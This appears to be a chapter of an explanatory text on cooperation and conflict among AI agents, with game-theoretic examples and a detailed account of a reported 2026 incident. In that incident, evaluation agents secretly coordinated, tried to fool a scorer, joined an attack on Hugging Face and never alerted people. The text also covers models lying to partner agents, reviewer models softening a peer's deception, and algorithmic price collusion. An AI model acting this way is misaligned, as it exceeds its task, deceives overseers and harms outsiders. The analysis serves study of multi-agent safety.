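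Results differed widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation, partly because it sometimes identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to remain unpredictable. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. A mechanism can therefore raise the group's total while leaving some principals with much less than others.

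Under Tewolde and colleagues' mechanisms, competition drove out the models that played badly, and the remaining population cooperated almost completely. That is good for the system as a whole, but it doesn't help a user whose agent is driven out. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, which had the same kind of competition but no such mechanisms, users who copied high earners mostly ended up with selfish agents.

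### Do rules still work when an agent has the wrong goal?

*CoopEval* instructed its models to maximise the same points that determined the results, so it didn't test agents with misspecified objectives. The flour game gives some idea of what would happen to such agents.

Suppose the two agents sign a contract under which an agent that hoards alone pays the other 2.5. The hoarder keeps 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation. The agent it exploits gets 2.5, more than the 1 it would get by hoarding too. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and neither has to pay when both cooperate.

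A mediator could achieve the same result without payment. It orders what each bakery needs if both agents delegate to it, and hoards on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 3 by also delegating and 1 by hoarding on its own.

The next table compares these rules with reward sharing at w = 0.7. Agent B has the objective its designer intended and responds sensibly to what A does. A's objective varies by row, and each cell shows what B's bakery gets.

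| What A has learned to pursue | Reward sharing | Contract | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Its own payoff minus half of B's | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Its own payoff, ignoring transfers of money | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| The largest possible order | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

The spiteful agent that defeated reward sharing cooperates under both of the other rules. Under the contract, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to it, while hoarding alone is worth 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. A transfer of 2.2 would deter a selfish agent but not this one, which needs more than 2.33. A designer who isn't sure about the other agent's goals should therefore set the transfer well above the minimum that would deter a selfish agent.

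The contract and the mediator have the greater advantage in the last row. No rule in the table can make an agent cooperate if it places the largest order regardless of the consequences, but the contract compensates B's bakery and the mediator stops B from cooperating alone. Reward sharing leaves B unprotected because B cooperates whether or not A does.

Somebody must be able to enforce a contract, and both agents have to accept it before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier result that players in the prisoner's dilemma will not reach cooperation if they can only promise payments unilaterally. Both sides must also trust any mediator. Payments work poorly when money can't replace what one side loses.

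Cooperation between the agents may also harm everyone else. In Huang and colleagues' price simulation, the cooperative outcome is for sellers to keep prices high, and a contract that penalised undercutting would help them do this at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion. A mechanism designer therefore has to decide whose welfare counts before making cooperation easier.

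### Changing what another agent's teacher believes

In the cases so far, each agent's training has depended only on its own designer. But when an agent learns from a person's feedback, other agents may be able to influence that person. They could then change the agent's objective without changing its code or reward.

Suppose two regions, North and South, share a weekly shipment of 100 vaccine doses. Each region can use 80. An agent in each region places the orders, and a local health official trains it by rating its decisions. If both agents request 80, the supplier gives each region 50. North's agent could send South's official many true reports of rare side effects, chosen to alarm her. She starts giving low ratings to large orders, and South's agent learns to request only 20. North then gets 80.

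South's agent can do the same to North's official. The table lists the doses each region receives, minus 2 if its agent prepares such reports, with North's result first.

| | South sends no reports | South alarms North's official |
|---|---|---|
| **North sends no reports** | 50, 50 | 20, 78 |
| **North alarms South's official** | 78, 20 | 18, 18 |

If South's agent sends no reports, North's agent gains 28 by sending them. If South's agent has already succeeded, North's agent can order only 20 doses whether or not it retaliates, so it would lose 2 by retaliating. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one region's agent manipulates and the other region loses, so both agents have a reason to act first. If they act at the same time, each region gets 20 doses and 60 go unused.

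An audit would find nothing wrong with South's agent, because it learned accurately from its official and its orders match her ratings. The specified utility has changed, because her ratings no longer reflect what she would want with a balanced view of the evidence. Better training would only make the agent follow the distorted ratings more closely. North's official could penalise her agent for the reports, but her region gains 28 doses from them.

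Language models will distort information for similar reasons when the setting rewards it. Huang and colleagues simulated two drones exploring a grid, only one of which could see the value of each square. That drone reported the values to its partner, and was instructed to maximise the team's score first and its own second. Across eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false. It mostly made good squares look slightly worse and mediocre ones slightly better, so that its partner would leave the best squares for it. The drone was lying to another agent and its lies affected single decisions, whereas a person's distorted feedback would shape an agent's behaviour long afterwards.

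South could protect itself by controlling the information its official receives. She could wait to give her ratings until she knows how many people fell ill, and somebody other than North's agent could choose the safety reports she reads. Blocking all messages from North would go too far, because some could help both regions. For example, South's official would want to know if North had 30 doses left over. A useful test is whether she would give the same ratings after seeing the evidence the sender left out.

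## Would the problem disappear if all agents had the same objective?

Many of the failures so far began with a difference between two agents. Agent A ignored a fine that agent B took into account, and the van-sharing agents had different standards of fairness. Giving every agent the same objective would solve some of these problems completely, but it would leave others in place and make a few worse.

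### What a common objective would fix

If both flour agents want to maximize the two bakeries' average payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 3, hoarding by one agent at 2.5 and hoarding by both at 1. Each agent then does better by cooperating whatever the other does (3 against 2.5, or 2.5 against 1), so they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, when all the agents rank outcomes identically, the outcome they rank highest is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can reach an outcome it prefers by changing its own action.

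The contract dispute would also be easier to settle. An agent with private evidence could share it, since the agent would gain nothing by bluffing. Its promise to pay in instalments would be credible for the same reason.

A shared objective also makes agents easier to predict. An agent can work out what its partner will do by asking what it would do in the partner's place. An observer has fewer payoffs to estimate, four instead of eight in a two-player game with four outcomes.

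Agents have the same objective only if they pursue the same outcomes. Giving them the same instructions or using copies of the same model doesn't guarantee this. In the energy experiment, four copies of one model each looked after their own electricity supply and drained the reserve they shared. The instruction "look after your own household" gives each agent a different objective because each has a different household.

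### Same goal, different conventions

Agents with the same objective can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two delivery robots often meet in a narrow corridor. Each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. If one developer's robot learned to keep left and the other's learned to keep right, they collide every time, even though they have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and distinguish it from conflict, in which the agents' goals differ.

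The robots can also get stuck with a poor convention. Suppose the right-hand side is wider, so that both robots get 3 by keeping right and 1 by keeping left. A pair that has settled on the left will stay there, because a robot that switches alone causes a collision and gets 0. Somebody has to switch both at once, which is easy if the developers talk to each other and harder if they don't know that their robots will meet.

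### Agents that agree with each other but not with their principals

Suppose both flour agents have learned to maximise their combined order. A small order is 1 pallet and a large one is 5. Each bakery can use only 1 pallet, which earns it 3, and it loses 1 for every extra pallet because the flour spoils.

| Agent A's order | Agent B's order | Agents' utilities | Bakeries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
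| Small | Small | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Small | Large | 6, 6 | 3, −1 |
| Large | Small | 6, 6 | −1, 3 |
| Large | Large | 10, 10 | −1, −1 |

Both agents place large orders, which is the best of the four outcomes for them and the worst for the bakeries. On Sourbut and colleagues' scale, the agents' collective alignment is a perfect 1, but each agent's alignment with its own bakery is about 0.08. If one agent served its bakery properly, it would disagree with the other agent, but the bakeries would average 1 instead of −1.

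Agents could come to share an objective if their owners all bought the same model, or if several developers trained their models on the same flawed reward.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together towards a goal that no person had given them. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

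Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents' tasks differed, but a general way to fool the automated scorer would have helped every agent, so their interests largely coincided.

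The agents' cooperation was impressive, and would have pleased a designer who saw it in a public goods game. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and handed over their notes when their runs were ending. METR didn't notice any free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to get information that only the others could use. One agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

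The agents had trouble with conventions. One tried to reply to a colleague's personal mailbox before the colleague had created it. Another announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI also quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

Few agents objected to the attack itself. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it joined in. Many agents did so even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes some agents that declined. METR searched the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

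The agents' motive remains uncertain. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail and believes the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, which is closer to the account that Fortune (2026) gave in July. But OpenAI also says reasoning about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the right answer.

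Both accounts are consistent with a shared goal of passing the test by illegitimate means. The agents also shared the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

It is less clear that similarity between the agents caused the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has run the same evaluation with a more varied group. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Some agents may also have been following orders instead of pursuing a common goal. METR's classification lists an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour, as a reason for 25 of the 100. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised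 and stopped, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which would deliberately make them less willing to go along with other agents.

### Agreement at the customers' expense

Cooperation between agents can also harm people none of the agents serve. Hammond and colleagues call cooperation *collusion* when it occurs in settings where we want agents to compete, such as markets.

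The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined how stations' margins changed, meaning the difference between the price of petrol and what it costs the station. They could not observe directly which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in four signs of its use, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these signs changed within four weeks of each other, and about 20% of stations met this test.

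Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters often supports such purchases. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, report in a summary that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

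The pattern suggests the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasts alone should also have helped stations without rivals. Clark and Ershov also describe a likely mechanism. After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

An invented example shows why quick matching keeps prices high. Two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100. If one cuts its price by 1 cent and takes all the customers, it earns 9 cents on 2,000 litres, or €180 a day. It gains €80 if its rival takes a day to match the cut, but only about €3 if the rival matches it within an hour. After that, both stations earn only €90 a day, so a cut that is matched so quickly isn't worth making.

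The study doesn't prove collusion. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively, and the software didn't need an explicit agreement to produce this result. They also don't know whether competing stations used the same product. If the stations did, a single program could have coordinated their prices, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out who uses which software.

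Each station's software presumably maximised that station's own profit, so strictly speaking the stations had no common objective. Having them all maximise their joint profit would have been worse for drivers, because no station would have had a reason to undercut another. In the smallest markets, one station that still set its prices the old way seems to have been enough to prevent the price increase.

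### Principals who want different things

Agents that act for different people should sometimes want different outcomes. Suppose a delivery of flour is worth 100 to a bakery and costs the mill 60 to supply. Any price between 60 and 100 benefits both, and their total gain is always 40. If both agents care only about the total, neither has a reason to prefer a price of 80 to one of 99, which gives the mill 39 and the bakery 1. The bakery's agent would also have no reason to hide from the mill that the bakery would pay up to 100. The bakery's owner would therefore be right to want an agent that bargains for her.

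The agents' common objective could include a fair split. But somebody would have to define fairness, and the owners might disagree about it, as the van-sharing agents did.

Nobody may have the authority to impose a common objective anyway. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide deployments into three tiers according to how much common governance binds the agents:

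- Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. None of them controls the whole, and misaligned incentives cause new kinds of failure.
- In *open environments*, agents use public infrastructure with no central authority.

A single objective is realistic mainly under singular governance. OpenAI had that authority over its agents in July, so authority alone is not enough. Under federated governance, organisations can agree on limits more easily than on goals. Two bakeries and a mill could all require their agents to report stock honestly, keep contracts and stop when a person tells them to, while each agent still bargained for its own principal. In open environments, even these limits are hard to enforce.

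### When does disagreement catch mistakes?

Differences between agents make coordination harder, but they can also stop an error from spreading. Suppose a bakery sends out an order only if two agents approve it, and each agent approves 10% of bad orders. If their errors are independent, both approve a bad order only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% of bad orders still get through.

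For cases in between, let p be each agent's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Bad orders that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the failure rate. Adding more agents may not help. If every copy of a model misses the same 5% of bad orders, a thousand copies will still approve that 5%.

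Agents with independent errors also block more good orders. Suppose each agent wrongly rejects 5% of good orders. Two agents with identical errors together block 5% of good orders, while two with independent errors block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The bakery has to decide whether catching more bad orders is worth losing more good ones. It probably is if a bad order could bankrupt the business, but probably not if the worst result is a few stale loaves.

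The check depends on the agents making different mistakes. Two agents that share the bakery's objective can still catch each other's mistakes if their training and information differ, while agents with different goals can share a false belief. A single owner would therefore do best with agents that share an objective but make different mistakes. Buying them from different developers may help less than she hopes, since the most capable models gave similar answers to many of Mazeika and colleagues' questions, perhaps because they were trained on overlapping text.

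The July incident suggests that copies of an agent can be a weak check on one another. None of the 1,200 agents tried to alert a person. If each had independently had even a 1% chance of trying, the chance of that outcome would have been about 1 in 170,000. The true chance must have been far lower for almost all of them, as one would expect if they shared the same training. The agents occasionally restrained each other. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But both were using a hacked system at the time, and METR considers it likely that the agent that objected took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

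METR met the same difficulty in its investigation. It had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to review them. METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When METR asked a second reviewing agent to look at the case again, it replied that the first reviewer might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it. METR saw no sign that either reviewer was lying, but acknowledges that it might not have noticed.

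A check from outside the group might have worked better. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on this evaluation. The estimate is OpenAI's assessment of its own system, made in hindsight.

A developer can measure whether the agents' errors are independent instead of assuming it. She could give both of the bakery's agents the same 1,000 faulty orders and count how many each approves. If each approves 100 and their errors are independent, about 10 orders should get past both. If 60 get past both, the correlation between their errors is about 0.56, and the second agent catches only 40 of the first one's 100 mistakes.
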